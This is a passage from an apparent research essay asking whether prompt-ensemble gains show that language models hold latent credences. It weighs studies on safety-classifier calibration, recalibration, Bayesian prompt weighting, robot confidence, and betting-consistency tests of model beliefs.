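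A sceptic might point instead to the habit, shared by all 15 models, of overestimating small quantities and underestimating large ones, so that their answers tended towards a few million. A straight-line trend of this kind explained a median of 17% of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič do not claim to know what caused the rest, though the causes could include similar training texts and features of the problems. Averaging cannot distinguish a false belief from a habit of answering, because it removes neither.

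### The choice of prompts

Cox and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for averaging. They represent the possible wordings of a question as equal arcs of a circle, and imagine a rule for choosing wordings that visits every arc equally often in the long run. A theorem about long-run averages then implies that the mean over the chosen wordings approaches the mean over the whole circle, which they take to be the model's true distribution of responses to the question.

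The theorem shows that the average of the samples converges, but the average of random samples from any set of numbers approaches that set's mean, even if a random number generator produced them. The claim that this mean is the model's own uncertainty needs a separate argument, and Cox and colleagues assume that every wording deserves the same weight.

The average depends on how prompts are weighted whenever different kinds of wording lead to different answers. Suppose prompts that ask whether an event will happen average 0.7, and prompts that ask whether it will fail to happen average 0.5 after subtraction from one. An equal mix gives 0.60, while a mix with nine prompts of the first kind for every one of the second gives 0.68. In both cases, the averaged prediction has a lower Brier loss than the individual predictions have on average, so we can't use this guaranteed gain to tell which number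 is the credence, if either is.

Messing's model deals with part of this problem by restricting which prompts can be grouped together. It assumes that all variants in a group measure the same thing, so they must share the same task, content, answer format and level of reasoning. The choice of variant within a group can matter little. Accuracy on a large multiple-choice test ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four variants, although overall accuracy can hide changes on individual questions that cancel out. But prompts with a different answer format would form a different group, and the restriction doesn't determine which group measures the credence.

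Other parts of the prompt may cause more variation than the paraphrasing of the question. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small language models acting as various characters. They varied the wording of the character description, the wording of the questionnaire item, the task instruction and the symbols for the answer options, while keeping the meaning the same. In most of the models, changing the instruction or the symbols changed the answers more than paraphrasing the description or the item did. An ensemble that only paraphrases the question keeps one instruction and one set of symbols, so their effects become part of the shared error that averaging cannot remove.

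Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, found a much stronger dependence when measuring preferences. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, in five different formats. In one format, the models chose between two outcomes, and in another they gave the rate at which they would trade one for another. Five models gave enough usable answers for the main analysis.

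The particular combination of model, format and outcome accounted for 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's. Only the other 12.4% would persist if the format changed. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 formats to rank a model's preferences with a reliability of 0.8. Preferences therefore have a small component that is shared across formats, and a defender of the view could say that averaging is meant to find it. Credences might also be more stable than preferences, because most questions about preferences have no right answer to keep the replies consistent.

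### Measuring a credence or eliciting a useful probability

Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a credence, which aims to find out how confident the model is, from eliciting a probability, which aims to get a number with a useful property such as good calibration. The elicited number does not need to match anything inside the model. A system could be well calibrated merely by imitating a person who is.

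Keeling and Street argue that researchers usually have the first aim, because many want to train models that are honest about their own confidence. This aim requires an observable number that tracks the credence, but they find no satisfactory rule for inferring the credence from such a number. A rule that uses the probability of "Yes" after one particular question arbitrarily favours that wording over others with the same meaning.

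Keeling and Street mention a version of the natural proposal to average over wordings in a footnote, and reply that it would need "independent theoretical motivation", meaning a reason to expect signs of the model's credences to appear reliably in the average. We have such a reason for a mercury thermometer, because physics explains why mercury expands as it warms. Averaging its readings helps because each reading already depends on the temperature.

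Keeling and Street discuss sampling temperature, a number by which software divides the logits before turning them into probabilities. A user can change the probabilities substantially by changing this number. If two answers have logits of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 1, but 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. Presumably the user does not change the model's credence by doing this. Keeling and Street suggest that 1 is a non-arbitrary choice because it is typically the value in training. The mixture of prompts has no comparable default. One could copy the mixture that real users write, but it would change with the users, and a model's credence should not change with who uses it.

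### Credences as predictors of new answers

Defenders can reply that science often accepts hidden quantities without first having a theory of how they produce each observation. Positing a hidden quantity is justified if it predicts observations that weren't used to estimate it. Smolin and Wilder test credences this way, by inferring a number from some of a model's responses and using it to predict others.

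Convergence alone doesn't show that the average is a credence the model holds. If ten wordings average 0.7, a defender of this view should expect an eleventh to give something near 0.7, and should also expect the model to accept a bet that is favorable when the probability is above 0.6. If both predictions held, they would show that the average carries information about the model beyond the ten answers used to compute it.

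They would not remove the problem of shared errors. If the credence is 0.6 but the model always responds as though it were 0.7, then 0.7 will predict new responses better. Some defenders would answer that the credence is then 0.7, because they think having a belief consists in behaving as the belief predicts. Keeling and Street understand credences differently, as mental states that help to cause behaviour. On their reading, a number could summarise a model's responses very well even if the model had no such state. The two sides could agree on every prediction and still disagree about whether the model has a credence.

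### Good forecasts without credences

A third group does not need to settle the dispute, because a forecast can be useful whether or not it reflects a credence. If a forecaster cannot tell which prompt is best, the guaranteed gain over a randomly chosen prompt is reason enough to average. She can also choose the weights by testing them. If two families of prompts average 0.7 and 0.5, for example, she can try several mixtures on past questions, keep the one with the lowest loss and check it on new questions.

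Dixon (2026) develops a position of this kind in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, but does not claim to find a model's "true belief". In his example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After the prompt is reworded, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that a patient needs urgent attention, so Dixon adds their probabilities and gets 0.60 each time.

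He uses cases with a known reference probability to learn how to convert the model's figures into probabilities of the conditions themselves, so 0.60 might become a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent. He then tests the conversion on fresh cases. In experiments with two models, on financial text and simulated cases, the resulting estimates were more accurate than the probabilities the models wrote out. Paraphrasing changed the estimates little, but the order of the evidence in the prompt still affected them.

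A hospital could use such estimates without deciding whether the model believes anything. They are less useful to researchers who want honest models, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false. An accurate forecast can show that a model's statement is probably false without showing that the model believed it was false.

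## How far measured prompt-ensemble gains go beyond the guarantee

Sceptics and defenders of latent credences agree that a prompt ensemble must score better than its prompts do on average. They disagree about gains that Jensen's inequality does not guarantee, such as beating the best prompt or improving calibration. A defender can attribute these gains to a latent credence that averaging recovers, so a sceptic has to find another cause.

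### Fifteen wordings of a safety check

Weng and colleagues measured these gains for seven open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Each model labelled inputs from two collections as safe or unsafe, which gave 14 comparisons. The UnsafeBench test set contains 2,037 images, of which 38% are unsafe. HoliSafe-Bench contains 4,031 pairs of an image and a user's request, of which 43% are unsafe.

All 15 prompts required the label, U or S, as the first token. Five allowed no further text, five allowed a short explanation after the label, and five allowed a short explanation in a set format. The probabilities came from the first token, so the rules about explanations should not have mattered. The standard deviation of a model's 15 probabilities for one input still averaged between 0.16 and 0.30. Differences between prompts with the same output rules accounted for 87% of the variance, so most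 of it came from paraphrasing.

The table shows log losses averaged over the seven models. The "best prompt" is the one with the lowest loss on the test inputs, so nobody could have identified it in advance. The constant 0.403 is the share of unsafe images in UnsafeBench's separate training set.

| Forecast | UnsafeBench | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt | 1.390 | 1.795 |
| Best prompt | 0.968 | 1.057 |
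| Mean of 15 prompts | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Constant 0.403 | 0.666 | 0.685 |

The mean beat the average prompt in all 14 comparisons, as guaranteed, and beat the best prompt in 13. One of those 13 wins was well within sampling error: for Qwen3-VL-30B on UnsafeBench, the mean scored 0.623 and the best prompt 0.629 (lower is better). The mean lost to the best prompt only with the same model on HoliSafe-Bench, where it scored 0.857 and the best prompt 0.666.

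The mean also had a lower expected calibration error than the best-calibrated prompt in 10 of the 14 comparisons. The four exceptions all came from two models, Qwen3-VL-30B and MiniCPM-V.

The constants in the table suggest an explanation for these results that is less favorable to the view that language models have credences. A defender of that view might otherwise find the results encouraging, since an average that recovered a credence could well have the best score.

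The median prompt, which ranks eighth of the 15 by log loss, did worse in all 14 comparisons than a constant answer of 0.5, which doesn't require looking at the images. Even the best prompt did worse than 0.5 in eight of the comparisons.

Much of the gain from averaging can be matched without using the inputs. On UnsafeBench, averaging the prompts' predictions gives a log loss 0.766 lower than that of the average single prompt. Predicting 0.5 for every input gives a loss 0.697 lower, which is 91% of that gain. On HoliSafe-Bench, predicting 0.5 every time does better than the ensemble.

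The base rate is a harder constant to beat. On UnsafeBench, the mean had a lower log loss than a constant 0.403 for six of the seven models, and its average loss was 6.2% lower than the constant's. On HoliSafe-Bench, it had a lower loss than the constant for only two of the seven, and its average loss was 8.5% higher.

### How overconfidence produces the surplus

Suppose that under one wording a model gives a probability of 0.95 to whichever label it chooses, and the label is right 70% of the time. Its average log loss is

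0.7 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.3 × (−ln 0.05) = 0.036 + 0.899 ≈ 0.93.

A constant prediction of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Changing every 0.95 to 0.7, without changing which label is chosen, lowers the loss to 0.61. The whole improvement comes from lower confidence, since the answers contain the same information as before.

Weng and colleagues found overconfidence of this kind in every comparison. The median prompt's average confidence in its labels exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. On UnsafeBench, the median prompt for Google's Gemma 3 had an accuracy of 74.9% and an average confidence of 99.1%. Its confidence was above 90% for 94.5% of its errors, and its log loss was 2.468.

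Giving every label the same confidence would have corrected most of this. If Gemma's confidence had always been 0.749, the same labels would have scored 0.563, better than the 15-prompt mean's 0.654. The published accuracies allow the same calculation for the other comparisons. In nine of the 14, the median prompt would have beaten the mean if its confidence had always equalled its accuracy. This correction needs correct labels only to find the accuracy, but it ignores differences in the model's confidence between answers.

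Averaging makes a similar correction without labels, because when prompts disagree, their mean probability is closer to the middle. Even one dissenting prompt can make a large difference. If 14 prompts give the correct label a probability of 0.001 and one gives it 0.5, the prompts' average log loss is 6.5, while the log loss of their mean probability is 3.4.

Averaging can produce this gain even when the predictors have no information, as with the random number generators described earlier. Fifteen generators that answered 0.95 or 0.05 at random would each have a log loss near 1.52, but their average would score about 0.72. An ensemble can therefore beat its best prompt by a large margin just by averaging out overconfident noise.

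The prompt with the lowest log loss can still have a high error rate. Weng and colleagues used UnsafeBench's training images to find the prompt with the lowest log loss, and it was the same for Gemma and Qwen3-VL-8B. With this prompt, Gemma mislabelled 51.5% of the images and Qwen 58.7%, compared with about 29% and 31% for the median prompt. Its log loss was lowest because a smaller share of its errors were confident. For Qwen, 28.9% of the errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with a median of 70.6% across the prompts.

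On HoliSafe-Bench, the equivalent wording was again Qwen's best prompt by log loss, but it separated safe from unsafe inputs no better than chance. So the best prompt the ensemble beat there provided almost no useful information.

Weng and colleagues compared 13 ways of combining the answers without labels. The ordinary mean had the lowest log loss in 12 of the 14 comparisons, while averaging the log odds had the lowest in only one and usually ranked near the bottom. The two methods differ most when some answers are extreme. For answers of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2, the ordinary mean is 0.73 and the log-odds average is 0.93.

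Defenders who assume that errors cancel in log odds should regard 0.93 as the better estimate of the credence. That number scores worse than the ordinary mean, which suggests that the mean does better because it is more cautious. This is not evidence that the model has no credence, since its credence might be overconfident. In that case, though, improving the score would mean moving away from the credence.

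### What averaging does to the ranking

We can separate information from confidence with AUROC, which Cox and colleagues used to compare right and wrong answers. For a safety check, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. A constant forecast therefore has an AUROC of 0.5. Making the scores more or less extreme doesn't change the AUROC as long as they stay in the same order.

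| Forecast | Average AUROC over 14 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.500 |
| Median prompt | 0.722 |
| Mean of 15 prompts | 0.731 |
| Best prompt | 0.758 |

The ensemble's AUROC of 0.731 is well above chance, so its predictions contain information about the inputs, but the typical prompt already contained most of that information. On AUROC, the mean beat the median prompt in nine of the 14 comparisons and never beat the best prompt, whereas on log loss it beat the best prompt in 13. If averaging had revealed much better judgments hidden by noise, the ranking of inputs should have improved too.

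Averaging helped more consistently on a related measure that gives more weight to the highest scores, where it beat the median prompt in 13 comparisons. So it improved the ranking somewhat, but far less than it improved the log loss.

The small improvement also indicates that the prompts make many of the same mistakes. Suppose that scores for safe and unsafe inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, that each prompt has an AUROC of 0.722, and that the prompts' errors are independent. Averaging 15 such prompts would give an AUROC of about 0.99. The real scores do not follow bell curves exactly, and a few of the prompts were much worse than the rest, but the measured 0.731 is so far below 0.99 that the errors must be strongly correlated.

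Agreement between the prompts was also informative about their accuracy. Weng and colleagues sorted the inputs by how much the 15 probabilities varied. In the 10% of inputs where they varied most, the prompts gave the wrong label between 44% and 53% of the time. That is close to inevitable, because if 15 labels are split almost evenly, about half must be wrong whatever the correct answer is.

The tenth with the least variation is more interesting. There the prompts were wrong between 13% and 33% of the time in 13 of the comparisons, and 40% of the time in the other. If they had agreed only because the model called everything safe, they would have been wrong on about 40% of inputs overall. Their agreement must usually have had something to do with the image. (If the inputs in this tenth were mostly safe ones, then the low variation was itself a clue to what they contained.)

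### One recalibrated prompt against fifteen

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities to better match the frequencies in a set of labelled examples. Temperature scaling multiplies all the log odds by one number, which moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can correct a tendency to call too many inputs unsafe. Isotonic regression fits a flexible curve that never falls.

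Weng and colleagues tried each of the 15 prompts on UnsafeBench's 8,109 labelled training images, with each of these correction methods and with no correction, and kept the best of the 60 combinations for each model. They also chose a correction for the 15-prompt mean. They then tested the best combination and the corrected mean on UnsafeBench's test images and, without further adjustment, on HoliSafe-Bench.

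| Forecast | Prompts per input | UnsafeBench, log loss | UnsafeBench, ECE | HoliSafe-Bench, log loss | HoliSafe-Bench, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected mean | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| Recalibrated single prompt | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
| Recalibrated mean | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Constant 0.403 | 0 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.026 |

On UnsafeBench, where the test images resembled the training images, one recalibrated prompt beat the recalibrated mean for all seven models, with an average score of 0.546 against 0.566. This fits the view that the ensemble's earlier advantage came largely from correcting overconfidence, since it disappeared once a single prompt received the same correction. However, the comparison favours the single prompt because the researchers used the labels to pick it from 15, and a typical prompt would probably have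 done worse.

On HoliSafe-Bench the order reversed. The recalibrated mean had a loss of 0.651, against 0.680 for the recalibrated single prompt, and did better for six of the seven models. Both forecasts had already been corrected for overall confidence, so defenders of credences in language models have a better argument here than they had with the original scores. In their model, an answer is a credence plus an effect of wording. If that effect depends on the kind of input, a correction fitted to one prompt should work less well on new inputs than a correction fitted to the average.

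Gemma's difference of 0.100 makes up about half of the total advantage across the seven models. Some of that difference may come from the method of correction, because the search paired the single prompt with isotonic regression for Gemma and one other model, while every mean used Platt scaling. For the five models that used Platt scaling for both the single prompt and the mean, the average advantage was about 0.018.

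Barometers have no credences, but averaging several faulty ones could have the same advantage in a new climate. The result shows that using many prompts protects against the quirks of any single prompt, whatever the prompts have in common.

Before recalibration, the mean beat a constant 0.403 on HoliSafe-Bench for two models, and afterwards it did so for five. Three of the ensembles that had lost to the constant therefore contained useful information, but their overconfidence had hurt their scores more than that information helped.

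Even after recalibration, the probabilities were not fully comparable across the two collections. A threshold on the recalibrated mean that wrongly flagged 5% of safe training images flagged 6.0% of safe test images in UnsafeBench and 17.4% of safe inputs in HoliSafe-Bench.

### Earlier ensembles and learned weights

Few earlier studies compared an ensemble with both its best prompt and a constant prediction. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues reworded prompts and shuffled the order of answer options, and reported that this significantly improved calibration in models trained to follow instructions. According to Weng and colleagues, that study compared the ensemble with the average performance of individual prompts. For a convex score, Jensen's inequality already guarantees that the ensemble does at least as well as that average. Jiang and colleagues also found that individual prompts could have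 a lower ECE than the uncorrected ensemble after temperature scaling fitted to each dataset, so one of the first studies of the method already showed that recalibration was important.

In *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, Tonolini, Aletras and colleagues (2024) replaced the equal weights with weights learned from a small set of labelled examples. They reported significantly better calibration than several alternatives on a range of text-classification tasks. *Textual Bayes* likewise treats prompts as parameters of a statistical model and learns about them from a small training set.

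The Bayesian method chooses the weights wᵢ to maximise

Σ wᵢSᵢ − Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ,

where Sᵢ is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that prompt i gave to the correct answers. The first term rewards prompts that predicted well, and the second rewards spreading the weight. With weights that sum to one, the solution makes each wᵢ proportional to exp(Sᵢ). If one prompt's log loss is lower than another's by 0.1 per example, then after 20 examples it has e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight, and after 50 examples it has e⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight. With enough examples, nearly all the weight goes to the best prompt.

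These weights depend on which answers were correct, so they are designed to find the truth rather than the model's opinion. If a model firmly held a false belief, the method would give more weight to wordings that hid it. A gain from learned weights is therefore even weaker evidence of a credence than the same gain from a plain average.

### A judge of images

Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which of two computer-generated images people would prefer, and tested it on about 14,400 pairs for which they had human choices. In the set-up they report most fully, each ensemble had ten prompts, and they had 20 labelled examples for choosing a prompt or learning weights.

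| Forecast | Log loss | Brier loss | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompt | 1.002 | 0.271 | 66.7% | 0.780 |
| Prompt most accurate on the labelled examples | 0.618 | 0.152 | 81.2% | 0.897 |
| Plain average | 0.473 | 0.151 | 80.4% | 0.897 |
| Bayesian weights | 0.547 | 0.147 | 81.0% | 0.897 |
| Weights that vary with the image | 0.430 | 0.135 | 82.0% | 0.900 |

The plain average had a much lower log loss than the selected prompt, but the two had the same AUROC, almost the same Brier loss and similar accuracy. A few very confident errors by the selected prompt would produce this pattern, because the log score penalises such errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The plain average had a worse ECE than the selected prompt (0.142 against 0.127).

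Averaging does better in the comparison with a random prompt, raising accuracy from 66.7% to 80.4% and AUROC from 0.780 to 0.897. Jensen's inequality guarantees neither gain. The answers must have shared information about which image people preferred, with errors that partly cancelled, because the average of uninformative answers is still uninformative. These gains are much closer to what the defenders' model predicts than the small change in AUROC in the safety study.

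The last row comes from Slyman and colleagues' new method, which sorts images into groups and learns separate prompt weights for each group. In one demonstration, a prompt that began by describing the judge as a landscape artist received the most weight for pictures of fields and skies. If different wordings suit different images, some of the variation between them reflects useful skill rather than noise around a fixed credence.

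Slyman and colleagues also tested pairs of images made from the same caption, where the people shown differed in traits such as age or gender. They assumed neither image was better, so an unbiased judge should be 50% confident. The judge's average confidence was 83.9% with a random prompt and 65.6% with the average of ten prompts.

Random choices could explain part of that fall. If each prompt had favoured one of the two images at random, with the same average confidence, the ten-prompt average would have had a confidence of about 58%, and no more than about 60% however the individual confidences were distributed. The measured confidence was 65.6%, so the prompts tended to favour the same image. If the researchers were right that neither image was better, this shared preference was a bias rather than information about quality.

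### Robots that followed other instructions

Zollo and Zemel averaged a robot model's confidence over 20 rewordings of an instruction and compared the average with the confidence under the original instruction. The original was not part of the ensemble, so Jensen's inequality did not guarantee an improvement over it. In the six main settings, which covered four models in simulation, averaging lowered log loss in all six and Brier loss in five. For the model OpenVLA on spatial arrangement tasks, expected calibration error fell from 0.088 to 0.053 and log loss from 0.533 to 0.477.

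However, OpenVLA succeeded in 82.8% of those trials, and a constant forecast of 0.828 would have had a log loss of 0.459. Based on the published success rates, always forecasting a setting's success rate beats the ensemble on both Brier and log loss in five of the six settings. Nobody would know that rate exactly before the trials, but the comparison shows that the averaged confidences revealed little about which trials would succeed. Similarly, when Zollo and Zemel replaced each trial's confidence from the original instruction with the average for its set of tasks, the Brier loss generally changed little.

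Underconfidence limited the gain in one setting, where averaging reduced the ECE of the model UniVLA only from 0.162 to 0.157. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of its trials, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.028 of the original ECE, and the rest must have come from underconfidence.

These confidences are also hard to treat as readings of one credence, because each came from the probabilities of the tokens for the robot's next movement, and rewording the instruction often changed that movement. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA's first movement exactly matched the original in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the type of task, although the differences were usually small. Many of the averaged confidences therefore concerned movements that the robot never made.

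### Sorting the gains

We can sort these findings by the least that would be enough to produce them.

| Finding | What is enough to produce it |
|---|---|
| The mean of 15 safety prompts beats the average prompt on log loss in 14 of 14 comparisons | Jensen's inequality |
| GPT-4o's average beats a random prompt on log and Brier loss | Jensen's inequality |
| The mean of the safety prompts beats the best prompt on log loss in 13 of 14 comparisons | Noise or overconfidence |
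| The same mean beats the best-calibrated prompt on ECE in 10 of 14 | Noise or overconfidence |
| Robots' averaged confidences beat the original instruction's on log loss in 6 of 6 settings | Noise or overconfidence |
| GPT-4o's average is less confident about images of equal quality | Noise or overconfidence, with some shared bias |
| The mean of the safety prompts beats the base-rate constant for 6 of 7 models on UnsafeBench and 2 of 7 on HoliSafe-Bench | Information about the input |
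| The same mean has an AUROC of 0.731 | Information about the input |
| Averaging raises GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.7% to 80.4% | Information that the prompts share, with errors that partly cancel |

In the middle rows, an average could beat the best prompt because of noise or because the model has a credence, and the win alone doesn't show which is responsible. The advantage of the recalibrated mean on HoliSafe-Bench is hard to classify. The recalibrated mean and the forecast it beat both needed information to score as well as they did, but the gap between them partly reflects better calibration on unfamiliar inputs, which reducing noise would also bring.

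An averaged forecast could beat a constant even if only one of its prompts were informative. In the safety study, however, the median prompt's AUROC of 0.722 and the small gain from averaging suggest that most of the prompts elicited much the same information, as we would expect if one credence influenced all the answers.

We should also expect this if the model has no credence, because all 15 prompts came with the same image and went through the same network. Suppose part of the network responds to knives, and its activity makes the token U more probable under every wording. The answers would then agree, rank inputs better than chance and beat a constant forecast. We could conclude that the network detects knives and that knives are associated with the label "unsafe", but not that it has a degree of belief that the input is unsafe. Weng and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's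 first-token probabilities can disagree with the answer it then writes, so it is unclear which a credence would have to match.

For Gemma, the prompt with the best log loss had an AUROC of 0.366 on the training images, which means that the model usually gave safe images a higher probability of being unsafe than it gave unsafe ones. Subtracting every answer from one would have given an AUROC of 0.634, well above chance. The answers therefore contained real information about the images, but anyone who took them as expressions of belief would have to say that the model believed roughly the opposite of what that information supported.

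## What evidence could distinguish a credence from a useful average

If a model has a latent credence, that credence should affect the probabilities the model writes, the bets it accepts and the decisions it recommends. Jensen's inequality does not imply any of these effects.

The earlier answers of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.2 have an ordinary mean of 0.73 and a log-odds average of 0.93. A better score would not show which of these averages describes the model. A researcher could test this by offering the model a bet that wins 1 point if the event happens and loses 4 if it does not, which is worth taking only at a probability above 0.8. If the model regularly accepts bets like this one, 0.93 describes its behaviour better, even if the events do not happen.

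### Sixteen answers to each case

Smolin and Wilder ran a test of this kind on nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains, and each model gave 16 outputs per case. In the first domain, the model read 12 facts about a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

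| Type of output | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Written probability | 1 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| Choice among five options | 2 | From very unlikely to very likely, or a range of probabilities |
| Plain decision | 1 | Screen the patient or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
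| Decision with error costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient |

The examples in the last three rows are the same decision problem. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the bet's expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.2. Screening has a lower expected cost than not screening when 1 − p is less than 4p, which again means p is above 0.2. With a payoff or cost ratio of r, the threshold is 1/(r + 1). Smolin and Wilder used ratios of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

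### One number behind the answers

Smolin and Wilder's latent credence, z, has one value for each case, and the written probability varies randomly around it. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes follows

log odds of yes = α + β × log odds of z,

where β is positive. With α = 2.77 and β = 2, for example, the language model says yes 4% of the time when z is 0.05, half of the time when z is 0.2, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. A larger β makes the switch from no to yes more abrupt. Each decision has its own α and β, and the five-option questions follow a similar formula. Once z is fixed, the 16 outputs are independent of one another, so z has to account for everything that makes them vary together.

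The requirement that β is positive comes from decision theory. Let u₁ be the advantage of screening over not screening if the patient has the disease, and u₀ the advantage if not. The expected advantage is

u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)z.

Screening is more worthwhile for a patient who has the disease, so u₁ is greater than u₀ and the expected advantage rises with z. Someone who usually but not always picks the better option should then say yes more often as z rises. Without some restriction like this, no set of answers could fail the test, because a single number can encode any set of answers. For example, the digits after the decimal point in 0.1101 could stand for yes, yes, no, yes.

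Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on about 64% of the cases, used 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and kept 20% for the test. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgments. They did not need to know who had kidney disease or who was the werewolf, because they were predicting only the language model's answers.

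They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the more capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second latent number or replacing the straight-line formula with more flexible curves did not detectably improve the predictions.

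For the best models, the written probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the other answers gave together. A prompt ensemble would therefore add little for these models, at least on these tasks. Averaging can help weaker models more, because their single answers were poorer summaries of the rest, but there is also less evidence that those models have one credence to recover.

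### New framings and new domains

A further test used one formula for all the thresholds, bets and error costs:

log odds of yes = α + β × (log odds of z − log odds of the threshold).

Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β on two of the three framings and predicted choices in the third. They did the same with the three domains, and finally changed the framing and domain together. For the most capable models the predictions stayed accurate, with AUROCs close to 1 and about 60% to 80% of the variance explained. The predictions were considerably less accurate for weaker models.

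The weaker models answered yes more often as z rose in every framing, but the level of z at which they switched to yes depended on the framing. The probability at which they accepted a bet was often higher than the probability at which they made an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities. One could equally say that the number inferred from one framing is wrong for another, which is a problem for identifying that number with a credence.

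### Beliefs that change with the reasoning

Capable models usually write out reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning varies from one attempt to the next. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then collected five probabilities after each piece. Typically, about half of the variance among a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

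Suppose a model's answers to one case have a variance of 0.01, half of it due to differences in reasoning. If five answers follow the same reasoning, the formula for correlated errors gives their average a variance of 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 0.006. If each answer follows its own reasoning, the variance of the average is 0.01/5 = 0.002. The second average is more stable, but it is harder to say what it measures. If the model reaches a new credence each time it thinks a case through, the second average is an average of five credences, like the average opinion of five people.

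In a second experiment, the two models answered all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning predicted each other better than answers that followed different pieces. Answers that followed different pieces still predicted each other better than chance, so a model's attempts at a case have something in common even when their reasoning differs.

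### The common-input objection

All 16 prompts about a patient contain the same 12 facts, and a simple formula applied to those facts could also produce answers that move together. A program could compute a risk score that rises with age and adds fixed amounts for diabetes and high blood pressure, print the score when asked for a probability, and compare it with 0.2 when offered a bet at four to one. It would pass the concordance test easily, though few people would say it believes anything about the patient.

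*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that a formula of this sort describes some choices of language models quite well. Four small models, each with and without extra reasoning, chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety. Freedman and Toni fitted one weight per attribute to each model's choices, and the weighted sum predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. When the models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the formula only 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper calls this pattern "superficial belief", meaning that the models act as if they had stable priorities but can only partly report them.

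The transfer to new framings rules out one version of the objection, that a model learned separately to recommend screening for elderly diabetics and to write high probabilities for them. Those two habits would produce related answers, but they wouldn't explain why the same patients fall on the right side of a bet at nine to one. To get that right, a system has to convert the odds into a threshold and compare it with something. But the risk-score program can do this too, with one extra line of code. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could have written down an estimate of 15% and compared it with the 10% that the bet required.

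A *simple* formula is less plausible in the other two domains. A dozen weights may be enough for a list of medical facts, but a formula that takes a conversation among Werewolf players as input is much harder to write. A crude rule, such as counting how many players accuse the target, might still account for many of the answers.

Whether this evidence shows that a model has beliefs depends on what a belief is. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if the hypothesis that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. On that view, Smolin and Wilder's results are direct evidence that capable models have credences. An interpretationist may also have to accept that the risk-score program has a credence of a very limited kind, or else require that the hypothesis predict a system's actions over a wider range of situations than that program can handle.

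Realists such as Keeling and Street require an internal state that helps cause the behaviour, so they treat successful prediction only as a reason to look for such a state. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that those results are evidence of belief.

### Changing the state inside the model

Answering the realist's question requires experiments inside the network. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each chosen answer. They then asked the same questions again with an option to abstain. The earlier probability predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant knowledge or any single feature of the question's text. This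 is some evidence against the common-input objection, but the study summarised each question's text in ten numbers, which may miss much of what the network extracts from it.

Next they altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activity while leaving the text of the questions unchanged. They took the difference between its activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and its activity on questions where the preference was weak, then added or subtracted that difference. This moved the abstention rate from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from probability moving from abstaining to the answers, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

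The text stayed the same, so a risk score computed from the text alone could not explain that change. But the researchers had defined high confidence partly by a low probability of abstaining, so the pattern they added may include a mere inclination to answer. If the pattern carried a credence, adding it should also change behaviour unrelated to abstaining, such as betting.

### Incoherent probabilities

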